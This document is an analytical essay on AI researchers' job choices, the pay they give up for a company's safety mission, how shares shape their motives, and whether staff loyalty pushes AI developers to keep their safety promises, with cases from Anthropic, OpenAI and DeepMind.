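Zeki also found that, of the specialists who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. So many would be unlikely to choose Meta if safety were the main reason for leaving. They probably left for a variety of reasons, with some attracted by Meta's pay and others by Anthropic's mission.

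Prominent researchers have moved between AI developers in almost every direction. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in 2026, the fourth of its co-founders to leave within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI, according to Axios. Several of Meta's expensive recruits also went to OpenAI. Many senior people who left DeepMind did not join another big developer. David Silver, who led its work on game-playing AI, founded a start-up now valued at $5.1 billion, and four others, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, left in August to start another.

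Even a company devoted to safety can lose people to a competitor that offers more money. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025.

### Other reasons to stay at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff may have stayed because they expected their shares to rise. Ajay Agrawal, an economist who has talked to some of the researchers Meta approached, told MacLellan that many thought their shares in a smaller company might end up worth more than Meta's offer. Others told him they cared more about the mission and believed their work could shape the future of civilization. Amodei has said that staff stayed both because they believed in the mission and because their equity could rise in value.

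Staying at Anthropic paid off very well. When Burleigh wrote about the refusals in August 2025, the company's latest valuation was $61.5 billion. When it listed in November 2026, it was worth $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. Ignoring the new shares it issued in between, a stake worth $4 million in 2025 had grown to nearly $100 million. Nobody could have counted on such a rise, but even a chance of it was worth a lot. If a researcher held $10 million of shares and saw a one in four chance of that rise, with the shares worthless otherwise, the expected value of staying would be about $60 million. That would make up for most of the $100 million she turned down.

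Shares can't fully explain why Anthropic's staff stayed, because OpenAI's staff also owned valuable shares in a fast-growing private company and left more often. Thinking Machines Lab lost co-founders who presumably had large stakes. However, Anthropic may have looked like a better investment than either. It was younger and smaller than OpenAI, so its shares had more room to rise, and its models were already popular with programmers. It is especially hard to tell whether staff believe in the mission or the stock when the company tells recruits that customers will trust careful AI.

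The motives of Anthropic's staff may also have changed. Axios reported in 2026 that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock market listing, and a source said Amodei was worried about people joining for the money. Several current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving to get such shares. The people in SignalFire's figures joined when Anthropic was small and its prospects were uncertain, so they may have been more devoted than those who joined later.

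Computing power matters a great deal to researchers, but it doesn't explain their moves between companies well. DeepMind has Google's chips and Meta has spent enormous sums on its own, yet both have lost many people. Researchers care about how much computing power their own projects receive, though, and they might get more at a smaller company.

Autonomy explains more of the difference in retention. Anthropic employees told SignalFire that the company welcomes debate and gives researchers a lot of independence. DeepMind became more restrictive while its ratio of hires to departures was falling sharply. It reorganized around the Gemini models, tightened its internal review of papers and held some back for six months. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined an AI research laboratory "suddenly" found themselves building products for Google. DeepMind has also lost 13 of the 29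 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

This fits Stern's results and suggests that retention can change sharply for reasons that have little to do with safety. But Zeki saw only that the departures coincided with the new rules. DeepMind staff also complained about low morale and Google's position in the AI race, and rivals were offering them more money during the same years. Anthropic also sells products, so some researchers who move there from DeepMind to do open-ended science may be disappointed.

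People also follow their colleagues. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed John Jumper from DeepMind to Anthropic. Murati had recruited 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her start-up. Such moves are not independent decisions, so the three departures to Anthropic may reflect one person's preference for the company and two people's friendship with him. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and knew many people there, which probably accounts for some of the 8 to 1 ratio, but this explains the even larger imbalance with DeepMind less well.

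Safety could explain some of these other attractions. If the first employees joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and later ones joined to work with them, the reputation for safety helped to recruit both groups. The second group might stay even if the company became careless, as long as their colleagues stayed too. Their loyalty saves the company money but gives it little reason to remain careful.

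Finally, Anthropic may keep people because it interviews every candidate about culture and values and picks those who fit. Jennifer Chatman, who studies company culture at the University of California, Berkeley, told MacLellan that people who choose an employer for its culture perform better and stay longer, but that culture never makes up for weak pay. In her view, a company should first match market pay and then use its culture to choose among applicants. That would lower turnover without a mission discount on pay.

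### Data that could separate the explanations

The most useful data would be several offers made to the same researcher at the same time, as in Stern's study, together with the offer she accepted. For each offer, an economist would record the salary, the shares, the promised computing power, the freedom to choose projects and the number of former colleagues at the company. The researcher would also rate how careful she thinks each developer is. The economist could then assume that she picks the offer with the highest value, where

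value = salary + a × shares + b × computing power + c × freedom + d × colleagues + s × safety rating

The values of a, b, c, d and s would be the ones that best predict researchers' choices in the data. Since salary is in dollars, s is the yearly pay a typical researcher would give up for one more point of safety. If s were close to zero with the other features in the equation, safety wouldn't be what attracts people.

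It would be important for AI researchers to rate the companies before receiving any offers, because afterwards they may give a high rating to whichever one they have decided to join. They should also say what they expect the shares to be worth. Two researchers could accept identical offers from Anthropic, one because she expects its share price to triple and the other because she trusts its leaders.

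To measure what a company saves, the economist would instead compare the offers themselves, as Stern did. With 66 biologists, his standard error was about 0.1, or roughly 10% of salary. Detecting a 4% discount would require a standard error of about 0.02. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a similar study would need 25 times as many people, or about 1,650. Fewer would be enough if more of them had offers from both kinds of employer, but recruiters or the companies would probably still have to supply the data.

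Anthropic's fixed offers would make it easier to measure how much extra pay candidates would give up to work there. The company could ask candidates about their other offers and see how the acceptance rate falls as those offers rise. If most candidates still accept when a rival offers 20% more, they value something about Anthropic at 20% of their pay or more, though the acceptance rate wouldn't show what it is.

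Anthropic may already be able to test whether its mission makes employees stay longer. It could compare employees who joined in the same month, at the same level and with the same share grant, but scored differently in the values interview. Both groups would have experienced the same company growth and rise in share price. If those with higher scores stayed longer, that would be good evidence that the mission matters. The comparison would probably understate the mission's effect, because Anthropic never hired the candidates who cared least about it.

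## Why the saving depends on keeping safety promises

A researcher who took a job because her employer was careful about safety has less reason to stay if it stops being careful. She may leave, protest or ask for more money. Her employer then loses what it was saving on her, so it has a financial reason to keep its safety promises as well as make them. How strong that reason is depends mostly on whether staff find out about broken promises and whether they mind.

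### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose a developer saves S a year on staff because of its reputation for safety, and would save C a year by cutting its safety work. If it makes the cuts, staff discover them at a rate of p a year, and the developer then permanently loses the saving of S. It discounts future money at a rate of r a year.

If the company stays careful, it keeps S forever, which is worth S/r today. If it cuts, it gets C forever, worth C/r, and keeps S only until staff find out. That temporary saving is worth S/(r + p), because both discounting and the growing chance of discovery reduce the value of later years. Staying careful is therefore better if

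S/r > C/r + S/(r + p)

which simplifies to

C < S × p/(r + p)

For example, if S = $2 billion, p = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the reputation is worth $20 billion to a company that stays careful but only $5 billion to one that cuts safety. The cuts have to make up the $15 billion difference, so they lose money if they save less than $1.5 billion a year.

| Discovery rate p | Average time until discovery | Cuts don't pay if they save less than |
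|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | $1.94 billion a year |
| 1 | 1 year | $1.82 billion a year |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | $1.50 billion a year |
| 0.1 | 10 years | $1.00 billion a year |
| 0.03 | 33 years | $0.46 billion a year |
| 0 | Never | $0 |

The last row matters most for safety. If staff can't observe some piece of safety work, their loyalty gives the company no reason to do it. Suppose a company could save $1 billion a year either by releasing models without the promised tests, which staff would notice within about a year, or by doing the tests carelessly, which they might not notice for decades. In this example, only the careless testing would be profitable. A company that wanted to save money and keep its staff would therefore protect the safety work employees can see and cut spending on the rest.

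If safety work costs more than S, the developer's offset ratio is below 1 and, as in Rosen's model, it gains by dropping the work even if the cut is discovered instantly. Once a developer has lost its reputation over one cut, it has no staff savings left to protect, so in the model it has no reason to keep the rest of its safety work.

The $1.5 billion limit also depends on how impatient managers are. If they think the next year or two will decide the race, they might discount the future at a rate of 1 instead of 0.1, which would lower the limit to about $460 million. The limit also falls, to about $1.1 billion, if the company restores its safety work when staff find out and regains its reputation two years later. But the model leaves out customers and regulators, who may also punish a broken promise.

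### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Citing half a dozen sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips.

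Few people could check this promise. The team knew which of its requests had failed, but most other employees, and anyone considering a job at OpenAI, did not. Even the team didn't know exactly what the company owed it. One source told Kahn that the promise could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. A vague promise lowers p because nobody can say when the company broke it.

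The shortfall became public after about ten months, which might suggest that p is fairly high, but a sample of known broken promises leaves out any that nobody discovers. OpenAI also made departing staff sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticized it, which discouraged people from talking. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing it.

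The people who cared most did leave. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. By August, only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, more powerful systems remained, according to a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Nearly half had left within months, while SignalFire's retention rate for OpenAI as a whole implies that around 18% of staff left each year.

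Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and he told Goldman he couldn't speak for everyone who resigned. Some may have left because the company had dissolved their team. Still, a gap this large is good evidence that safety staff are unusually ready to leave an employer they no longer trust.

Their departure probably cost OpenAI very little in lost savings on pay. If all 30 had been accepting $500,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere, which is a generous guess, OpenAI was saving $15 million a year. A fifth of its computing power was surely worth far more. The threat of losing these people could deter OpenAI from breaking its safety promises only if their research was hard to replace or their exit discouraged many others from working there.

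OpenAI's leaders denied that they had stopped caring about safety. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said they needed to keep raising the level of safety work with each new model and put more emphasis on testing models under development. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". The company also created a safety committee and put Zico Kolter, who studies AI security, on its board. However, Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 OpenAI disbanded another team, which worked on readiness for advanced AI, and moved its members elsewhere.

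### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. In early 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. The company attributed the change to competitive pressure and a lack of regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

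Anthropic changed the policy openly, so if staff had considered the change a serious breach, many should have left soon afterwards. There is no sign that they did. Huxiu's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), a hostile Chinese article about the company, put voluntary turnover at only 1%, though without a period or a source. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February and wrote of how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". But according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he didn't specify why he was leaving, so his exit can't count as a reaction to the policy.

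Staff may have accepted the explanation. A promise to stop alone does little good if less careful rivals carry on, and some employees may have thought the promise was a mistake from the start. Anthropic also seems to want a collective version of the promise it gave up. In June it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

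A serious weakness of the simple model is that staff also judge their employer against the alternatives. A researcher who accepts lower pay to avoid careless companies will keep doing so as long as her own is clearly more careful. Suppose staff rate Anthropic 7 out of 10 for care and its best rival 4, and the saving is proportional to the gap. If Anthropic slips to 6, it loses only a third of S. With the earlier numbers, the limit falls from $1.5 billion to $500 million a year, which would make many more cuts profitable. If every developer slipped by a point together, none would lose any of its saving.

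The actual gap in safety between Anthropic and OpenAI may be small. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C in its summer 2026 safety index, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. If researchers also think the two companies are this close, even a small lapse could erase Anthropic's advantage.

There don't seem to be any reports of AI researchers asking for more pay after a company weakened its safety work. Private requests could easily have gone unreported, though, because they are much harder to see from outside than departures and protests. The nearest evidence is Krueger and colleagues' finding that Swedish companies paid 1.5% to 1.9% higher wages in years when they got bad press.

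### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Employees have to stay at Anthropic for six months before any shares vest, so he left with none, as he told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

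If Coxon's grant was typical, he gave up about $415,000 in shares that he would have received by working two more months. That figure is six months' worth of Anthropic's share costs, which average about $830,000 a year per employee, at the value recorded when the company made the grant. Most of the evidence on what researchers will sacrifice for their principles comes from people who turned down offers and kept valuable shares, so his case is unusually clear evidence, though it covers only one person.

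Coxon, however, resigned because he objected to the AI race itself, which he thought would force even a careful company to cut corners later. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. eWeek reported that he called the company "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and didn't believe it was cutting corners. So a developer can lose people who expect it to break its safety promises later, even if it has kept them so far.

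The case does show how quickly staff can spread a concern once they speak out. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately answered Huamani's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Two of Coxon's colleagues backed parts of what he said and kept their jobs (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.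 Staff who speak this freely and stay probably raise the discovery rate more than those who leave quietly, because they can also see what the company does next.

### The split with the safety movement

Most of Anthropic's early employees had come from the AI safety community, but by the time the company listed its shares in November 2026, some of its old allies had turned against it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

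An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. This fits the point about relative reputation, because if developers competed for trusted status, each would lose more from a lapse.

A break with this community could hurt Anthropic's future hiring more than its retention, because committed recruits are likely to consult people like Adler before they apply. But Nolan's evidence is a handful of interviews, including some with former employees who said the company had at times struggled to maintain its safety culture, and it doesn't show how many potential recruits have changed their minds. The critics also object to Anthropic building ever more capable models, which it does openly and defends. Other researchers may want to join for that reason, if they think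 a careful company should lead AI development.

### Can staff talk themselves into it?

The model assumes that staff who see a cut to safety will recognize it as one. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until around August 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there, doubts this. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argued that people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

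He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing it forward as desirable. An employee who accepted each step as a small departure from the last might never have felt she had to resign. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (DoNews, 2026) reports that Zarkesh said he recognized how far this reasoning had shaped his own judgment only after leaving. He also cited the change to the pause commitment as an example of competitive pressure, but credited Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators and delaying the training of its next model.

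Kokotajlo had made a similar point about OpenAI two years earlier. He told Goldman that majority opinion and people's own incentives shape what counts as reasonable inside a company, so it is no surprise that AI companies conclude that their winning would be good for humanity.

In the model, p is then the rate at which staff observe cuts multiplied by the chance that they see a cut as a betrayal. If they observe one cut a year and see 30% of cuts as betrayals, p is 0.3. If they learn to excuse most cuts and see only 5% as betrayals, p falls to 0.05, and the limit drops from $1.5 billion to about $670 million a year. Departures make this worse over time, because the staff who can't excuse a cut are the ones who leave. Shares give those who stay another reason to keep quiet.

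Amodei's way of managing could make staff either quicker or slower to notice when the company changes course. He said on a podcast that he speaks to staff without a filter and acknowledges problems, which should help them notice. But he also said that everyone at Anthropic has faith that the others are working for the right reason. People who trust their colleagues that much may be slow to suspect them, and they hear the case for each compromise from someone they believe.

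Hubinger's and Marks' posts suggest that Anthropic's safety staff haven't persuaded themselves that AI is safe. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more worried. But people who worry about AI won't necessarily hold their employer to its promises. Someone terrified of what a careless rival would build may be the most willing to excuse a compromise that keeps her own company ahead.

### Fewer critics at rival companies

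Matching workers to missions, as Besley and Ghatak describe, makes each organization more efficient but may make the industry as a whole less safe. If the most careful researchers gather at one developer, its rivals have fewer people who will object to a dangerous decision. Some of this concentration has already happened. Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov all left OpenAI in 2024, and a copy of a July 2026 letter's signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists them as Anthropic employees.

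The letter itself is some of the best evidence on where worried staff now work. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down at once, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduced a count of signatures from the evening of its release:

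| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. This is consistent with careful people having gathered at Anthropic, but it may partly reflect how easy signing was. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, so employees who joined them took little risk. OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, and OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development. Because the letter wasn't a protest against employers, it can't show how staff would respond to a broken promise. Even so, nearly a quarter of the people on akrolsmir's list signed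 anonymously.

The harm from losing critics depends on how many a company has left. Suppose each critic would expose a hidden cut at a rate of 0.02 a year, and a rival's more modest reputation saves it $500 million a year. With 30 critics, a hidden cut pays only if it saves the rival at least about $430 million a year. That threshold falls to $380 million if 14 of them leave, and to $190 million if only 3 remain. If the 14 join a careful company that has 500 critics and whose reputation saves it $2 billion a year, they raise its threshold of $1.98 billion by only about half a million dollars. These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because critics in a large company see different projects and each may notice something the others can't. But a researcher who wants to stop dangerous shortcuts may well be more useful where few of her colleagues share her concern.

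That assumes the rival listens to her, or that she can alert somebody who will. Superalignment researchers stayed at OpenAI for months without getting the computing power they wanted. Kokotajlo said safety staff there were increasingly marginalized. He felt he had probably made a positive difference but wished he had left sooner. The resignations may also have done more to expose OpenAI's unkept promise than staying would have.

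The sorting is also far from complete. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed the letter, including OpenAI's head of safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). During Anthropic's dispute with the government over military uses of its models, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist the same pressure, as TechRadar reported in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

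Safety researchers also move the other way. VKTR mentions Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic for OpenAI. And some of Anthropic's recruits don't come from a rival, so hiring them doesn't deprive one of a critic. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, came from a philanthropic funder to help design the character of Anthropic's models.

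## How pay in shares weakens the advantage, and what companies do about it

Shares made up nearly two thirds of Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026, which complicates the argument that a reputation for safety saves money on staff. If the share price rises, a researcher who took a lower offer may end up earning more than the higher one would have paid. The hope of a rise also attracts people who mainly want the money. Staff who own shares lose money when their company gives up sales for safety. Once they can sell their shares, many no longer need the job, which makes it easier for them to leave but also to object to the company's decisions.

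### Anthropic's listing

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, estimated that the company's 5,300 employees held $232 billion of shares at the offer price of $83, or about $44 million each. That average probably excludes the seven founders, who held about $19.9 billion each. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. If that was 10% of their holdings, their shares were worth about $261 billion at the offer price, enough to account for Fore's figure without the founders.

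The typical employee has much less than $44 million. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. If those 400 average $250 million, the other 4,900 average $27 million. The newest employees own almost nothing yet.

Staff could sell 10% of their stock on the first day, or $4.4 million of the average stake. They can sell another 35%, or about $15 million, after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how much they sold.

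The share price fell below the $83 IPO price within a week. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reported a close of $81.91 on 24 November, after a low of $75.61. The price then recovered, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported a record of $123.18 on 3 December. The table shows how the value of an average stake of about 527,000 shares changed, if its owner sold nothing.

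| Moment | Share price | Value of the average stake |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $44 million |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $59 million |
| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | $47 million |
| Low, 24 November | $75.61 | $40 million |
| High, 3 December | $123.18 | $65 million |

The $25 million gain between the last two rows took nine days. It equals about 60 years of the highest base salary Anthropic advertises for senior engineers.

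### When shares hide a sacrifice

Suppose a researcher turns down $1.5 million in cash for $500,000 in salary and $500,000 in shares. On the day she accepts, she gives up $500,000. She breaks even if the shares then double, and comes out $500,000 ahead if they triple.

Whether she made a sacrifice depends on what she expected when she accepted the offer. If she thought the shares had a 50% chance of tripling and would otherwise hold their value, the offer was worth $1.5 million to her on average, and she gave up nothing.

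Her employer still saves money. It could have sold the same shares to investors for $500,000, so she costs it $1 million, compared with the $1.5 million the rival would have paid. But the saving comes from her optimism about the company's growth. A careless developer with exciting prospects could save just as much, and a careful developer would lose the saving if its growth slowed.

The listing should shrink this kind of saving. While Anthropic was private, working there was one of the few ways to get its shares, so a researcher might have accepted lower pay for access to them. Now she can take the $1.5 million from another employer and buy $500,000 of Anthropic shares herself. Ignoring taxes, she ends up $500,000 richer than if she had joined Anthropic, whatever happens to the share price. If she joins anyway, she must value something else about the job.

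Shares from an employer still have one advantage over shares bought on the market. Companies often fix the number of shares at the start, so if a researcher gets $2 million of shares over four years and the price soon doubles, each year's portion is worth $1 million instead of $500,000. If the price halves, she can look for another job. She can't easily buy a bet with such a large gain if the price rises and such a small loss if it falls. Even so, Anthropic's future offers should be much better evidence of a mission discount than its earlier ones, because its shares now have a market price.

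### Who comes for the shares

A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Aline Lerner, whose company sells it, explained the appeal: "Spend a few thousand dollars, and now your salary goes up by $200,000". Candidates who care about safety might pay for coaching too, since they also want the job, so the coaching is mainly evidence of how valuable an offer has become.

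A rising share price can increase the number of committed applicants while reducing their proportion of the total. Suppose a young company attracts 300 able applicants, half of whom care about its mission. After its shares soar, it attracts 3,000, of whom 300 care. It has twice as many committed people to choose from, but if it can't identify them, only one hire in ten will be committed instead of one in two.

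People who join for the shares may look like ideal employees while the price rises, because they accept an ordinary salary and stay. If the price falls for a long time, they are likely to leave first, because their pay has shrunk and they have few other reasons to stay. Anthropic's share price fell in November, but too briefly to test this properly.

### What staff lose from a costly safety step

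If Anthropic postponed a model and its share price fell by 5%, its staff would together lose $11.6 billion.

| Shareholder | Value of shares | Loss from a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Recent hire (invented example) | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Average employee | $44 million | $2.2 million |
| Early hire | $100 million | $5 million |
| Founder | $19.9 billion | about $1 billion |

Early hires have the most to lose, and they probably joined when concern about AI was the main reason to do so. The $2.2 million loss is also much larger than the mission discounts in earlier studies. Men at the best-rated Swedish companies gave up 4.1% of their pay. A researcher who gave up the same share of a $1 million salary to work for a careful employer would lose $41,000 a year, and would take more than 50 years to reach $2.2 million.

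Some safety measures leave shareholders no worse off. Suppose a delay costs 5% of the company's value but removes a 10% chance of an accident that would halve it. That chance is an expected loss of 5%, so shareholders break even. If the accident was more likely than that, they gain. Staff who hold shares therefore have a good reason to support precautions that protect the company. The conflict between safety and the share price is over precautions that mostly protect other people, which are the ones a reputation for safety is supposed to pay for.

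Shares are more likely to influence which arguments employees find convincing than whether a model is postponed, because individual employees rarely make that decision. An engineer with $44 million at stake may be a little quicker to agree, perhaps sincerely, that a delay would only help careless rivals.

Anthropic has tried to keep the final decision away from people with a financial interest. A trust with no stake in the company can elect most of its directors. On most other matters put to shareholders, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share that has no economic value, according to Anthropic's prospectus. But the founders also own a great deal of ordinary stock, so only the trustees are free of that conflict of interest. And a board that takes a costly step still has to persuade its staff to stay.

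### When staff can sell

Vested shares don't tie an employee to her company, and the listing made them much easier to sell. Many of Anthropic's staff can afford to retire. The average employee could have sold $4.4 million of shares on the first day, and spending 4% of that a year would give her about $176,000 before tax.

Researchers who don't need their salaries can also act on their beliefs by refusing an assignment, criticizing their employer in public or resigning over a broken promise. That risk gives the company more reason to keep its promises. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned, but he still owned shares in OpenAI.

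Wealth may also increase how much pay staff would give up for a mission. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to a person's wealth, someone who goes from $2 million to $44 million would give up 22 times as many dollars a year for the same feature of a job. After a company lists its shares, it might be able to keep its devoted staff for very little extra pay but find it hard to keep the rest, however much it pays them.

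On the day Anthropic listed, The Information published a newsletter headlined *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* No exodus seems to have followed so far. The best-known departures came shortly before the listing. 信報's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI* reported that Catherine Wu, who ran product for the programming tool Claude Code, had gone to OpenAI, and that she was the third important employee to leave in under two weeks. 财闻's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 "失血"！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) reported a rumor that another of the three, Thariq Shihipar, was also joining OpenAI.

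Three departures are not many for a company of this size. Earlier estimates of Anthropic's annual staff turnover ranged from 4% to 11%. With 5,300 employees, that is 8 to 22 departures every two weeks, and some of those leaving will be well known. It is also too early to judge the effect of the listing, because staff can't sell most of their shares until after the annual results in 2027.

Which effect matters most depends on how much of her stock a researcher owns outright, whether she can sell it, and where the price is going:

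| Her position | If the price is rising | If the price is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Considering an offer | Shares attract people who want money and hide any sacrifice | Joining costs more, so it says more about her motives |
| Most shares unvested | Shares keep her there whatever she thinks of the mission | Shares hold her less, so the mission matters more |
| Most shares vested, but she can't sell | A costly safety step could lose her a great deal | She still wants to avoid further losses, but staying earns her little |
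| Most shares sold | She can afford to leave or to object | The same, and the fall costs her little |

Late hires are mostly in the first two rows. Anthropic's early hires have been in the third row and will start to reach the fourth in 2027.

### OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI is the best-known case of employees with shares opposing their board. It had given staff a financial stake since 2019. On 17 November 2023, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week.

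OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

The employees had several reasons to sign besides money, so their signatures don't prove that they did it for the money. The board had barely explained its decision. Many employees admired Altman, and many thought OpenAI's success was the best way to achieve its mission. In the letter, they appealed to that mission and complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with it. Refusing to sign also became awkward as more people signed. Ilya Sutskever signed even though he had voted to remove Altman, a vote he would hardly have cast if he had mainly wanted the share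 sale.

Signing also carried little risk, because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone and staff wouldn't have to leave if the board gave in. So the letter doesn't show how much they would have sacrificed, either for Altman or for their shares.

Because over 90% of employees signed, there is also little variation to learn from. The best test would be to compare employees who had a lot of shares to sell with those who had joined too recently to take part in the sale. If the first group signed much more often, money probably mattered, but they might also have signed because they had been there longer and knew Altman better.

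The letter does show how much power staff have when they agree. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and its independent directors, like Anthropic's trustees, had no shares to protect, but they couldn't run a company without employees. A board that wanted to halt a profitable project for safety might face the same threat from employees with much more to lose. It is less certain how employees would respond in that case, because OpenAI's board did not present Altman's dismissal as a safety measure.

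### Does money drive out other motives?

Besides changing who joins and what they stand to lose, shares might change what people care about. Paying someone for something she already wanted to do can weaken her original reason for doing it, an effect psychologists call crowding out.

A well-known example comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. When some Israeli day-care centers began to fine parents for collecting their children late, about twice as many parents came late. They seem to have started seeing the extra time as a service they could buy rather than a favor from the staff. Lateness stayed at the higher level after the centers dropped the fine.

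In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same economists sent high school students to collect donations for charity. Unpaid students collected about 239 shekels on average. Those who were paid an amount equal to 1% of what they raised collected 154, and those offered 10% collected 219, which was still less than the unpaid students collected.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments in a 1999 review and found that people who expected a reward such as money for an interesting task were less likely to continue with it once the rewards stopped. Praise had the opposite effect, and unexpected rewards had no clear effect.

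These experiments are only loosely related to share pay, because most of them used small rewards for a particular act, whereas an AI researcher gets the same shares whether or not she reports a danger that day. In another review, covering 183 studies, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) found that people's interest in a task predicted their performance better when rewards were linked indirectly to results than when they were linked directly. Shares in a company with thousands of employees are a very indirect reward, which suggests that shares alone are unlikely to destroy a researcher's concern about AI. A bonus for launching a model on time would be more worrying, because it depends directly on a result.

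High pay might instead put off committed people before they apply. Erika Deserranno tested this in Uganda for *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) by varying what potential applicants expected to earn in a new job promoting health. Higher expected pay attracted more applicants, but it also made the job seem less useful to the community and discouraged the most socially motivated people, which is close to what Amodei worries about. Such people stayed longer and performed better when hired.

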